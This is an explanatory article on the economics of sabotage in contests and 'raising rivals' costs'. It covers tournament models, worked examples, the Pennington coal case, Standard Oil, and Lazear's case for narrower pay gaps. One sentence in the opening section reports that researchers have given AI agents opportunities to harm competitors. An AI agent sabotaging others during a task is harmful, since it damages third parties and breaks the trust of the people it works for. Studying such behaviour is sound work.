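# Sabotage and raising rivals' costs in economic contests

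## How a contest makes harming a rival profitable

In economics, a contest is a situation in which people or firms spend resources they cannot recover to try to win a prize. A candidate who loses an election does not get the campaign money back, and a laboratory that comes second in a patent race has still paid for its research. Economists also treat lawsuits, sporting events and competition for promotion as contests, as *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) does. A tournament is a contest that awards prizes by rank, so only the order of performances matters. For example, the salesperson who sells the most gets the bonus whether they win by one unit or a thousand.

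A contestant can raise the chance of winning through productive effort, which increases the contestant's own output, or through sabotage, which lowers a rival's performance for the saboteur's material gain. Both are costly to the contestant. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in their survey of the economic literature, *Sabotage in Contests*, credit Dye (1984) and Lazear (1989) with the first models that let contestants choose sabotage as well as productive effort.

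In the 1890s John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen solely to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed. At Microsoft under Steve Ballmer, managers rated employees against one another. Those at the top received bonuses, and those at the bottom feared dismissal. An engineer there described colleagues openly sabotaging each other's work, though much of the sabotage was quiet, with people withholding information that a colleague could have used. Since 2025 researchers have also given AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools or acting in an environment) opportunities to harm competitors, which raises the question of how much of the older economics applies to them.

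### Sabotage, cheating, punishment and spite

In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage from similar behaviour mainly by motive. A saboteur harms a rival to improve their own chance of winning a prize. People who punish are usually reacting to a broken norm or unfair treatment, and often expect no material benefit. Spite, which the survey calls "nastiness", is a taste for doing damage. In money-burning experiments, for instance, some participants destroy other people's earnings although they gain nothing from it.

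Cheating is harder to separate from sabotage. A runner who takes a banned drug cheats by improving their own performance, without damaging anyone else's. But some acts are both cheating and sabotage. By one account, the boxer Sonny Liston wore gloves coated with a substance that irritated Muhammad Ali's eyes. If so, Liston broke the rules and made Ali fight worse. Sabotage can be legal, too. When the soup maker Progresso advertised that its rival Campbell's sold 95 soups containing the additive MSG, Campbell's sales in the United States fell by 4 to 5 percent. The survey also counts exposing a political opponent's lies as a useful sort of sabotage.

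Sabotage is harder to distinguish from punishment when the powerful set the norm being enforced. Burma's military rulers presented the house arrest of Aung San Suu Kyi as a punishment, but Chowdhury and Gürtler class it as sabotage of an electoral rival.

These distinctions help predict when sabotage will stop. Someone who sabotages for gain should stop when the gain disappears or the drawbacks outweigh it. A spiteful person may continue even then, and someone who sabotages as punishment may stop only when the grievance ends.

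### The payoff

Suppose one contestant wins a large prize and everyone else gets a smaller one. The prize spread is the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's. In the survey's model a contestant who is neutral toward risk tries to maximise:

*expected payoff = loser's prize + (probability of winning × prize spread) − cost of effort and sabotage*

A contestant receives at least the loser's prize whatever happens, so that prize affects whether they enter the contest but not how they behave in it. The probability of winning rises with a contestant's own effort and sabotage and falls with rivals' effort and sabotage. The last term covers the work of carrying out and hiding the sabotage, and the punishment a saboteur can expect if caught.

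How much sabotage is best? A contestant should keep adding to it as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs, and stop at the point where:

*gain in the probability of winning from one more unit of sabotage × prize spread = cost of that unit*

A contestant gains from more sabotage until its marginal cost equals the resulting increase in the probability of winning multiplied by the spread, which is the difference between the winner's and loser's prizes. This condition is (∂*p*/∂*s*) × Δ*w* = ∂*c*/∂*s*, where *p* is the probability of winning, *s* is sabotage, *c* is cost and Δ*w* is the spread. The same equation, with effort *e* in place of *s*, gives the best level of productive effort.

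Under the equation, some sabotage is always worthwhile if the first small act has almost no downside. A contestant abstains entirely only when the downside of even that first act outweighs its possible gain, for example because of a scruple or a penalty that applies to any sabotage.

The spread should include everything the contestant wants from winning, which may be more than money. IZA World of Labor's *The pros and cons of workplace tournaments* cites a laboratory experiment in which more than 40 percent of participants exerted costly effort to win a prize of $0.

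### A worked example

The usual starting point is the model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). Two workers each produce output equal to their effort plus luck, and the higher output wins. With sabotage added, each worker's output is their own effort minus the rival's sabotage, plus luck. Suppose the difference between the two workers' luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and 50, and the winner is paid 100 more than the loser. Effort of *e* costs *e*²/20 and sabotage of *s* costs *s*²/10, so sabotage costs twice as much as the same amount of effort.

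Before luck is counted, worker A leads worker B by (A's effort + A's sabotage) − (B's effort + B's sabotage). One more unit of effort raises A's output by one, and one more unit of sabotage lowers B's output by one, so either adds one to A's lead. The difference in luck is spread evenly over a range of 100, so each unit of lead adds 1/100 to A's probability of winning.

That 1/100 is the chance that one unit decides the contest. Most of the time luck decides it by a wide margin, and a little more work would not have changed the result. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) makes the general point that incentives come from near ties, and that their strength depends on how likely luck is to produce a near tie.

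With a spread of 100, raising the probability of winning by 1/100 is worth 1. The next unit of effort costs *e*/10 and the next unit of sabotage costs *s*/5, so worker A chooses *e* = 10 and *s* = 5, where each of these costs equals 1. Worker B faces the same costs and gains and makes the same choices. Each worker's average output is therefore 10 − 5 = 5, instead of the 10 it would be without sabotage, and each still wins half the time.

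Neither worker has gained anything from the sabotage, but each would do worse by stopping alone. Suppose payoffs are measured as the amount above the loser's prize. If both sabotage, each expects 50 from the contest, and subtracting 5 for effort and 2.5 for sabotage leaves 42.5. If neither did, each would keep 45. But if only A stops, A's chance of winning drops to 45 percent and A's payoff to 40, while B's payoff rises to 47.5. Sabotage is the better choice whatever the other worker does, yet both end up worse off than if neither sabotaged, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

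Sabotage is very wasteful in this example. If each unit of output is worth 1, the two workers together produce output worth 10 at a cost to themselves of 15. Without sabotage, they would have produced output worth 20 at a cost of 10.

In this illustrative example, the threat of sabotage leaves effort at 10, which makes the tournament look better than it does in many of the models that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, where contestants who expect sabotage also work less. Amegashie (2013), in an earlier overview also titled *Sabotage in Contests*, describes a two-stage model in which contestants can first raise each other's cost of effort and then compete. Nobody sabotages until the prize reaches a certain size, and beyond that point a larger prize increases sabotage but not productive effort.

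### Absolute and relative reward

Suppose the same two workers instead earn a piece rate of 1 for each unit they produce. This is an absolute reward, meaning that pay depends only on one's own result. Another unit of effort still earns a worker 1, so each again chooses *e* = 10. Sabotage earns nothing and has a cost, so each chooses *s* = 0, and average output is 10.

Lazear and Rosen showed that a well-designed tournament and a piece rate induce the same effort from risk-neutral workers. The example gives the same result for effort, but the two schemes differ once workers can affect each other's output, which the 1981 model left out.

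Harming a rival is profitable when a worker's pay depends on the rival's output, whether or not the prize is all-or-nothing. Lazear and Rosen also consider a worker who gets a higher payment for beating a fixed standard. This payment is all-or-nothing and can induce the same effort as a tournament prize, but a colleague's failure doesn't help anyone reach the standard. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, analyse a scheme without ranks, in which pay is a fixed sum plus a share of the difference between one's own output and the other worker's. Under this scheme, reducing the other worker's output by one unit raises pay as much as increasing one's own by one unit. With the costs of the example, the four schemes compare as follows.

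| Pay scheme | Effort | Sabotage | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate of 1 per unit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bonus of 100 for beating a fixed standard* | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tournament with a spread of 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed sum plus the full difference in output | 10 | 5 | 5 |

*Assuming that each worker's own luck spreads evenly over a range of 100 and that the standard lies within reach.

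In the last two rows, a worker's pay rises with that worker's own result and falls with the results of others. Economists call this relative performance pay, and it creates a motive for sabotage because workers earn more when others do worse. Nalebuff and Stiglitz remarked early on that competition can reward destructive activity if it hurts the rival more than oneself, whereas piece rates encourage people to cooperate when both would benefit. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* adds that workers may also be tempted to agree with co-workers that everyone will shirk, or to look for a job among inept colleagues.

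Employers have good reasons to compare people anyway. Ranking two performances is often easier than measuring either of them. Comparison also removes the effect of luck that everyone shares, so a teacher who grades on a curve need not know in advance how hard the exam will be. Some prizes also cannot be divided. O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1984), in *Economic Contests*, point out that a company has one chief executive, so the candidates for the post compete whether or not anyone designed a contest.

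O'Keeffe and colleagues also show that an employer can trade the size of the spread against the precision of measurement. If the luck difference in the example ran from −500 to 500, a spread of 1,000 would bring effort back to 10 and sabotage back to 5, because both depend on the spread multiplied by the likelihood of a near tie. An employer who wants to keep effort the same therefore can't reduce sabotage by changing the precision of the comparison. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) defends a narrower spread, which reduces sabotage but also reduces effort.

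### More than two contestants

In a contest with several rivals, extra effort improves a contestant's chances against all of them at once. Sabotaging one rival improves the saboteur's chances only against that rival, and gives the other contestants the same advantage. Amegashie attributes this point to Konrad, who called it the dispersion effect in 2000. It implies that sabotage should decline as the number of contestants grows. The argument depends on the sabotage having a single victim, because an act that lowers every rival's output together does not lose its value in this way.

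A saboteur with several rivals also has to choose which one to harm. If there is a single top prize and one rival looks certain to beat all the others, harming anyone else gains the saboteur nothing, so Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that the most able contestants usually attract the most sabotage. Able people who foresee this may choose not to enter. But when everyone except the last-place contestant gets the good prize, contestants do better to attack the weakest rival, so that someone else finishes last.

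### Rank and price

In all of these cases, harming a rival is profitable because someone has decided to reward contestants by rank or some other explicit comparison. Harm can also be profitable through the market price, without a prize or a judge. If a firm's competitors face higher costs, they tend to produce less or charge more. The market price then rises, and the firm earns more on what it sells, provided that its own costs have not gone up by as much. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for conduct by a firm that makes its competitors' production or sales more expensive. A firm can gain from this even if it cares only about its own profit and not about its position relative to others, because it sells in the same market as its competitors.

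## The Pennington coal wage agreement and the model of raising rivals' costs

One early case that economists analysed in terms of raising rivals' costs is the National Bituminous Coal Wage Agreement, which American coal operators and the miners' union, the United Mine Workers of America, made in 1950. The agreement set pay and required royalty payments into the union's welfare and retirement fund. Phillips Brothers Coal Company, a partnership, signed an amended version in about 1953 and went out of business at the end of 1958. When the fund's trustees sued Phillips for about $55,000 in unpaid royalties, Phillips counterclaimed, alleging that the union and certain large operators had conspired to push small companies out of the industry. The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965).

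### The alleged bargain

The U.S. Supreme Court's full opinion, in *United States Reports, Volume 381* (1965), sets out Phillips's allegations. Phillips claimed that the union and the large operators agreed that overproduction was the industry's main problem and that they should solve it by eliminating the smaller companies. The union would give up trying to control miners' working time. It would also accept rapid mechanisation, which would put many of its members out of work, and even help to finance the machines. In exchange, wages would rise as mechanisation made miners more productive, and the union would demand the same increases from every operator, including those that had no machines or could not afford to pay.

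Phillips alleged that the large companies and the union took several other steps to support the wage agreement. The companies agreed not to lease coal land to non-union operators. Together with the union, they persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity producer. They also urged the TVA to buy less coal on the spot market, where much of the trade was exempt from that minimum. Four large companies, two of which had received large investments from the union, then cut their spot market prices.

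A jury awarded $90,000 in damages against the union, a sum that antitrust law triples, and an appeals court upheld the award. In June 1965 the Supreme Court reversed the decision and sent the case back. It held that a union acting alone may seek the same wage everywhere, even if it suspects that the wage will put some employers out of business. But a union loses its exemption from antitrust law if it agrees with one group of employers to impose a wage scale on others. Phillips therefore had a valid claim if it could prove such an agreement.

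The union won on a different point, the trial judge's instruction that the jury could treat the approaches to the Secretary of Labor and the TVA as part of an illegal conspiracy if their purpose was to ruin small operators. The Court held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not violate the antitrust laws, even when the aim is to eliminate competition. It expressed no opinion on whether the remaining evidence was sufficient, so its decision does not establish that the large operators made the bargain.

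### Why the same wage costs some mines more

The Court remarked in passing that employers could hardly demand a way of computing wages that would cost one set of employers more than another because their production methods differ. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (1968) that a uniform wage can have this effect by itself. According to the summary of his analysis in Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the industry-wide contract raised costs more for small, labour-intensive mines than for large, mechanised operators.

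Suppose a small mine needs an hour of labour to produce a ton of coal and a mechanised mine needs half an hour. If the union wins an extra $2 an hour from every mine, a ton costs the small mine $2 more and the mechanised mine $1 more. Williamson assumed fixed proportions, meaning that a mine cannot replace miners with machines when wages go up. His argument also depends on someone holding the wage above the level that supply and demand would set. At the higher wage, more people want mining jobs than there are jobs, and some of them would work for less, so the union has to ration the jobs.

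The mechanised mine's relative advantage has grown, but its costs are also $1 a ton higher. It earns more only if the price of coal rises by more than $1 a ton.

### The dominant firm and the fringe

Salop and Scheffman built a general model to find out how far the price rises. In their model, a dominant firm sets the market price, and a competitive fringe of many small firms takes that price as given. Applied to the coal industry, the model treats the large operators as a single firm.

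Each fringe firm produces until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. Adding up the fringe firms' output at every possible price gives the fringe supply curve. Buyers who want more than the fringe supplies must go to the dominant firm, and what they want from it at each price is its residual demand:

*residual demand = market demand − fringe supply*

The dominant firm chooses the price and output on this curve that maximize its profit. Suppose it can also raise the fringe's marginal cost, perhaps at some expense to itself. At the old price, the fringe firms would now lose money on the last units they produce, so they produce less. Some of their customers turn to the dominant firm, which increases its residual demand.

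If the dominant firm's output is held constant, the strategy is profitable when it raises the price more than it raises average cost, which is total cost divided by the number of units. This is because profit equals output multiplied by the difference between price and average cost. The firm can usually increase the gain by adjusting its output. Scheffman and Higgins point out in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs* that the strategy may be profitable even if it fails this test at the old output, because it may succeed at a different one.

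### A worked example

Suppose coal sells for $20 a ton and buyers take 100 tons, of which the dominant firm supplies 60 and the fringe 40. The elasticity of demand is 0.5, so a 1 percent price increase reduces the quantity that buyers want by 0.5 percent. The elasticity of fringe supply is 2, so the same increase raises the fringe's output by 2 percent. If the price rises by $1, or 5 percent, buyers therefore want 2.5 fewer tons and the fringe produces 4 more.

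A new wage contract then raises the fringe's marginal cost by $2 a ton. The fringe reacts as it would to a $2 price cut and offers 8 tons fewer. If the dominant firm keeps producing 60 tons, there is a shortage of 8 tons at the old price. Each $1 increase in the price closes 6.5 tons of the gap, because the fringe produces 4 tons more and buyers demand 2.5 tons fewer. The price must rise by 8 ÷ 6.5, or about $1.23.

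The mechanised operator's costs rise by $1 a ton, so it gains about 23 cents on each of its 60 tons, or $14 in all. The fringe's output falls to about 37 tons, and its margin on each ton falls by 77 cents. If the contract had instead added $1.50 a ton to the mechanised operator's average cost, the operator would have lost about $16 at the same output.

The same steps give the general condition. Let σ be the dominant firm's market share, ε the elasticity of demand and εₛ the elasticity of fringe supply. The part of the fringe's cost increase that reaches the price is (1 − σ)εₛ ÷ [(1 − σ)εₛ + ε]. Dividing top and bottom by (1 − σ)εₛ, the strategy pays if:

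*ΔMC(fringe) / [1 + ε/((1 − σ)εₛ)] > ΔAC(dominant firm)*

The left side is the price increase at constant output, and the right side is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. With σ = 0.6, ε = 0.5 and εₛ = 2, the denominator is 1.625 and a $2 increase in fringe marginal cost again raises the price by $1.23. Other values change the result considerably.

| Dominant firm's share (σ) | Elasticity of demand (ε) | Elasticity of fringe supply (εₛ) | Price rise from a $2 rise in fringe marginal cost |
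|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | $1.23 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | $2.00 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | $0.57 |
| 0.6 | Infinite | 2 | $0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | $0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Infinite | $2.00 |

If demand for coal is infinitely elastic, buyers stop buying it when its price rises even slightly, perhaps because they can get oil at a fixed price. When the fringe cuts its output, its customers switch to oil and the price of coal doesn't change. The dominant firm gains nothing from the cutback, and it loses money if the strategy cost it anything.

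When the dominant firm has a larger market share, the fringe has less output to cut, which limits the price increase, but the firm collects that increase on more units.

The effect of fringe supply elasticity depends on what the comparison holds fixed. For a given increase in marginal cost, a more elastic fringe cuts its output more and so raises the price more. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) lists inelastic fringe supply among the conditions that favour raising rivals' costs. That holds if the comparison fixes how many units the fringe withdraws at the old price, since an inelastic fringe then brings back fewer of them as the price rises.

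### Where the difference in costs comes from

For a wage increase, the condition depends on how much labour each side uses. In the example, the price rises by about 62 percent of the fringe's cost increase. With fixed input proportions, the mechanised operator therefore gains from any general wage increase if it uses less than about 62 percent as much labour per ton as the fringe. For example, it would gain if it used half as much labour but lose if it used three quarters as much.

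The difference can also come from ownership. Suppose the dominant firm and the fringe each need one unit of an input per unit of output, and the dominant firm makes half of its own supply. A $2 increase in the input's market price then raises the fringe's marginal cost by $2 and the dominant firm's average cost by only $1, not counting what the dominant firm spent to raise the price. It can raise the price by buying more of the input than it needs, which Salop and Scheffman call overbuying. They show that a firm may do this even when it could produce the input more cheaply itself.

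Other ways of raising rivals' costs require little spending. A mandatory product standard may cost the dominant firm almost nothing if its products already comply. Exclusive contracts with shops can force a small rival to find more expensive ways of reaching its customers. A firm too small to influence the price can also gain from such measures, since it sells at the same market price as everyone else. However, it would need some other means of raising rivals' costs, such as a regulation.

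### Comparison with predatory pricing

For most of the twentieth century, antitrust lawyers who worried about firms attacking their rivals had predatory pricing in mind. In the classic account, a firm sells below cost until its rivals leave the market, then raises prices to recover its losses. Many economists came to doubt that firms would often do this. The losses are immediate, the later profits are uncertain, and new competitors may enter as soon as prices go back up. The predator also tends to lose money faster than its rivals, because it is larger and sells more at the low price.

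Salop and Scheffman argue that raising rivals' costs avoids these difficulties. A rival with higher costs cuts its output at once, so the dominant firm can profit without driving anyone out and has no losses to recover. It doesn't need more money than its rivals. Its threat to raise their costs is believable because carrying it out is profitable in itself. The increase can also be hard to reverse, since a signed wage contract or an official standard stays in force, whereas a firm can withdraw a low price the next day.

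A predator can combine raising rivals' costs with below-cost pricing. In their 1986 paper, Salop and Scheffman conjecture that predators seldom rely on below-cost prices alone. Phillips alleged such a combination, with high wages across the industry and low prices in the TVA spot market.

### When rivals or consumers are not hurt

Raising the fringe's costs sometimes benefits the fringe. In a simplified version of an example in the 1986 paper, buyers want 9 − *p* units at price *p*. The dominant firm has no costs, and the fringe will supply any amount at a price of 1, so the dominant firm can charge no more than 1. At that price it sells 8 units and earns 8, while the fringe sells nothing.

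Now suppose a new regulation makes each additional unit cost the fringe more than the last, so that it supplies only *p* − 1 units. The dominant firm's residual demand becomes 10 − 2*p*. It does best by charging 2.5, selling 5 units and earning 12.5. The fringe sells 1.5 units and earns a profit of about 1.1, up from zero. Its costs have risen, but the dominant firm no longer has to keep the price at 1. Salop and Scheffman call such an outcome collusive because only consumers lose.

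Even a measure that adds the same amount to every firm's costs can increase profits across an industry if new firms cannot easily enter. This happens when marginal cost rises by more than average cost and demand is inelastic. The price rises with the cost of the last unit, while the firms' average cost per unit rises by less.

Consumers usually lose because higher costs usually mean higher prices. But a strategy may make fringe supply so much more responsive to price that the dominant firm does better by charging less. If the strategy is an advertising campaign or a better product that rivals have to match, buyers may value the product more and be better off even at a higher price. Total welfare can increase even if the price doesn't change, because production moves from small firms with high costs to a large firm with lower costs. In the coal case, part of the cost increase was income for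 the miners who kept their jobs.

A court therefore can't infer that consumers suffered just because a firm's conduct raised its rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman propose asking separately whether the conduct was profitable for the dominant firm, whether it injured competitors and whether it reduced consumer welfare.

### Standard Oil and the railroads

The best-documented historical case concerns Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company. In *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, Granitz and Klein (1996) argue that Standard monopolised the petroleum industry in the 1870s through transportation, because that part of the business was hard to enter. Standard is also a familiar example of alleged predatory pricing. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* describes the accusation that it cut kerosene prices selectively to bankrupt other refiners and buy their assets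 cheaply.

The railroads that carried oil wanted to fix their rates and divide the traffic among themselves. As in any cartel, each member was tempted to cut its rates secretly and take more than its share. Standard Oil shipped enough from enough places to prevent this. When one railroad gained traffic, Standard moved its own shipments to the others until the agreed shares were restored. Liebeler notes in *Exclusion and Efficiency* that a railroad could keep extra traffic only until Standard made the correction, so cheating was pointless.

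According to Liebeler, the railroads gave Standard a rebate in return for this service, both on its own shipments and on oil that its competitors shipped. Granitz and Klein add that the railroads charged other refiners rates high enough to put them at a disadvantage, which helped Standard acquire them and kept new refiners out. Standard then bought crude oil cheaply and sold refined products at a monopoly price.

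Granitz and Klein also found that Standard's power over prices disappeared whenever the railroad cartel broke down. The model would predict this if Standard's position depended on its rivals' high freight costs. The pattern is harder to explain if Standard was simply a better refiner, since a railroad price war would not have made it worse at refining. Defenders of the company have long argued that the rebates only reflected the savings its shipments brought to the railroads. Those savings might justify a discount on Standard's own oil, but hardly a payment to Standard on oil its competitors shipped.

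Unlike in the basic model, where the dominant firm imposes costs on the fringe, here a group of suppliers raised their other customers' costs in return for help with a cartel. Klein (2012), in *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, criticises the government's original case for concentrating on the unfairness of the rebates to smaller refiners. Granitz and Klein's account still has rival explanations. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, acknowledges it as the dominant theory but considers Standard's success poorly understood.

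### Can rivals outbid the predator?

In the 1980s Salop and the law professor Thomas Krattenmaker turned the model into a legal test, which they set out in *Exclusion and Antitrust*. A court would first ask whether the conduct materially raised competitors' costs. If it did, the court would ask whether this gave the firm the power to raise its own price, or whether enough competition remained to prevent that. Their main example is the aluminium producer Alcoa, which in 1914 allegedly paid electric utilities to withhold power from its rivals. Alcoa bought no electricity from these utilities. The claim would fail at the first question if the rivals could have bought power elsewhere at the same price, and at the second if imports or stainless steel kept the price of aluminium down.

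Boudreaux replied in *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* (1990) that the victims would make counteroffers. In his example, an input costs $200 and a predator offers its suppliers $50 for every unit they refuse to sell to rivals. The rivals can offer $51 for the opposite promise, the predator can go to $52, and so on until the suppliers have collected all the available profit. Suppliers have an incentive to start such an auction by telling their other customers what the predator is planning.

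Krattenmaker and Salop had already answered part of this objection. If rivals have to pay suppliers to avoid being cut off, the payment raises their costs. The consumers who would bear much of the harm do not bid. Suppliers also may not need the excluded customers. Alcoa's utilities, for example, could keep selling power to steelmakers, carmakers and cities. Krattenmaker and Salop concede that some suppliers will hold out for more money, which makes excluding every rival unlikely.

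Boudreaux replies that a predator gains only if it escapes the payments its rivals have to make. He states as a general condition that it must be able to buy the input more cheaply than they can. This is a serious difficulty for exclusive supply contracts, where every firm can bid for the same input. It does not apply to Williamson's account of the coal agreement, in which the large operators paid the same wage as everyone else and had an advantage because they needed less labour. A small mine could not have escaped by offering the union more money, because a higher wage was the problem. It could perhaps have bought machines, and Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that their 1986 model leaves out such countermeasures.

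### Exclusion and ordinary competition

Liebeler makes a more fundamental objection, that every property right raises someone's costs. Ford would save money if it could use General Motors' factories without permission. Some airlines built computerised reservation systems that favoured their own flights, which made it more expensive for other airlines to attract passengers. But if the law gave the others free access, the airlines that had paid for the systems would bear the cost. Someone's costs go up whichever way a court decides, so Liebeler thinks the test gives the court no way to choose. He also argues that existing law could deal with the harmful cases. The railroads' arrangement with Standard Oil, for instance, was plain price fixing.

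Krattenmaker and Salop would reply that their second question, about power over price, protects most property rights from challenge. But an invention or a well-known brand may also let its owner charge more, so the question offers less protection than it seems to. They also suggest that courts strike out only the clause obliging a supplier to exclude others. This works well for a deal like Alcoa's, which contained nothing else, but it gives little guidance when a better product is what hurts rivals.

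Scheffman, one of the model's two creators, came to share much of this concern. About twenty years later, he and Higgins wrote that the lack of guidance on separating cost-raising strategies from "competition on the merits" was a serious limitation. They also found few credible instances in which the conduct significantly harmed competition, apart from cases involving the misuse of government, even though excluded firms tend to complain loudly. In their view, most of the past cases that Krattenmaker and Salop reinterpreted are unproven. They make an exception for Granitz and Klein's study, but supporting that single example took very extensive research.

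Scheffman had encountered the problem at the start. Around 1980 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American antitrust agency, asked him for a theory to support its case against the largest oil companies. The agency suspected them of overbuying crude oil to squeeze independent petrol sellers. He found a theory that worked, and the companies' documents showed that they were very worried about the independents. But the theory did not fit the facts, because the independents' market share was growing, largely because the big companies were selling them more petrol.

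The appeals judge Frank Easterbrook has recommended leaving the idea of raising rivals' costs "to the academy" for the foreseeable future. Scheffman and Higgins don't go that far, and one of their counterexamples is a case that Easterbrook helped to decide. JTC Petroleum, a road-surfacing contractor, could not buy the emulsified asphalt it needed. It alleged that rival contractors were rigging bids and had enlisted the asphalt producers to stop supplying it. The producers said that JTC was a poor credit risk, but they still refused to sell when it offered cash. They also charged the other contractors 3 to 18 percent more than contractors in a neighbouring region paid. The court thought a jury could infer that the extra money was payment for the boycott, and it allowed the case to go to trial. The remaining defendants then settled. Scheffman, who had been JTC's expert witness, says that the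 theory could not have decided the case without these facts.

### Use in antitrust law

Courts and agencies now use the idea mostly in cases about exclusive contracts and mergers. *The Appropriate Legal Standard and Sufficient Economic Evidence for Exclusive Dealing* (Salop, Pozen and Seward, 2014) discusses the FTC's decision against McWane, which had a monopoly in American-made pipe fittings. The commissioners found, by three votes to one, that McWane's exclusive-dealing policy had kept new competitors away from distributors and raised a rival's costs.

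A manufacturer that buys one of its suppliers may also raise its rivals' costs by charging them more for the input. But the merged company no longer pays a supplier's markup on its own input, which gives it a reason to cut its prices. *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* describes the two effects as inherent in the same merger and reports that economists expect the benefits to outweigh the harm in a wide range of cases, though not all.

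Salop's *The Raising Rivals' Cost Foreclosure Paradigm, Conditional Pricing Practices* argues that when a discount depends on a customer's loyalty, courts should examine that condition and its effect on consumers. Merely comparing the discounted price with cost, as in a predatory pricing case, would miss how the condition can deprive a rival of customers or suppliers.

Some enforcers have concentrated on conduct that is inexpensive for the firm engaging in it. The Department of Justice's *Cheap Exclusion*, a published speech, places most of the FTC's exclusion cases of the time in this category. Scheffman and Higgins likewise favour pursuing firms that misuse patents, legal proceedings or government rules against their competitors, where they find the evidence strongest. The other half of the *Pennington* decision limits such cases. The union and the large operators obtained a minimum wage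 from the Secretary of Labor that made it hard for small mines to compete for TVA contracts, but their joint request was legal, whatever its purpose.

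## Promotion tournaments and Lazear's case for narrower pay gaps

A firm gains from its rivals' higher costs because they raise the market price. Inside a company, whether an employee gains from a colleague's failure depends largely on the employer's pay scheme. In 1981 Lazear and Rosen explained why an employer might choose to reward rank, and in 1989 Lazear asked how those rewards should change when employees can damage each other's work.

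### Why firms pay by rank

If an employer can observe effort cheaply and reliably, the simplest scheme is to pay for effort, for instance by the hour. When effort is hard to observe, hourly pay encourages shirking, and the employer may do better by paying for output. That works well for salespeople, whose sales are easy to count, but badly for a chief executive, whose output is an effect on the profits of the whole company. The board can't observe how each candidate would perform as chief executive, but it can compare how well they do in their current jobs. Lazear and Rosen therefore expected firms to use piece rates for sales staff and contests for executives.

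Their theory also explains why a vice-president's pay may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have barely changed. If the president's salary is a prize, it doesn't have to match what the president produces. It makes vice-presidents, and everyone below them who hopes to rise, work harder in the years before the promotion.

Comparing two workers removes the luck they share, such as a recession that hits the whole firm, but adds the rival's own luck. If each worker's own luck has variance σ² and the shared luck has variance τ², the total variance is σ² + τ² under a piece rate and 2σ² in the comparison. The comparison is therefore less noisy only if shared luck varies more than individual luck.

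Employers who compete for staff can't keep widening the prize spread, because workers want higher pay for harder work. In Lazear and Rosen's model, the best spread makes another unit of effort worth as much to the worker as to the firm. In the two-worker example from earlier, a unit of output is worth 1 and a unit of effort raises the chance of winning by 1/100, so the best spread is 100. But this assumes workers can't sabotage each other.

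### The best spread when workers can sabotage

Lazear argued that when employers reward workers by comparing them with one another, a smaller pay gap gives workers less reason to be uncooperative. He concluded that some wage compression, meaning a narrowing of pay differences, is efficient among the workers whom the employer compares. The argument doesn't apply to the gap between a chief executive and a cleaner, who are not competing for the same job. It also doesn't depend on morale. Personnel managers often argue that more equal pay reduces disharmony, but Lazear thought this far from obvious, since better workers may resent earning little more than worse ones.

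The two-worker example shows how large the effect can be. With a spread of 100*t*, each worker chooses effort of 10*t* and sabotage of 5*t*, so average output is 5*t*. The effort costs (10*t*)²/20 = 5*t*² and the sabotage costs (5*t*)²/10 = 2.5*t*². For each worker:

*output net of costs = 5t − 7.5t²*

The employer has to count the workers' costs because the pay must make the job worth taking. Net output is highest where 5 − 15*t* = 0, so *t* = 1/3 and the best spread is about 33. If sabotage were impossible, net output would be 10*t* − 5*t*², which is highest at a spread of 100.

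| Spread | Effort | Sabotage | Average output | Output net of costs | Net output if sabotage were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 33 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 67 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 | −2.5 | 5 |

Once the spread exceeds about 67, the tournament is worse than having no incentives at all.

Narrowing the spread from 100 to 33 reduces output from 5 to 1.7, and net output rises only because costs fall. Amegashie explains that pay compression can also increase output if sabotage falls by more than effort, but Lazear acknowledged that this is not guaranteed. In the example, effort always falls by twice as much as sabotage, so an employer who looked only at output would think the policy had failed.

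The best spread depends heavily on the cost of sabotage. If sabotage costs *k* times as much as the same amount of effort, the best value of *t* is (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). The example has *k* = 2. With *k* = 4 the best spread is 60, and with *k* = 10 it is about 82. If sabotage costs no more than effort, workers destroy as much as they produce and the best spread is zero.

According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, Drago and Turnbull (1991) recommend giving up the tournament when sabotage is a serious threat. The example supports them, since a piece rate of 1 would yield net output of 5 per worker, six times as much as the best tournament. However, the employer can use a piece rate only if it can measure each worker's output, and one of the main reasons for paying by rank is that this is hard to do.

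Bose, Pal and Sappington (2010), in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, make a related case for identical pay within teams. In their model, team members may sabotage teammates so that the owner will adopt a pay scheme that suits them better. The owner can remove this motive by committing to pay everyone the same, even when some members are more able and contribute more.

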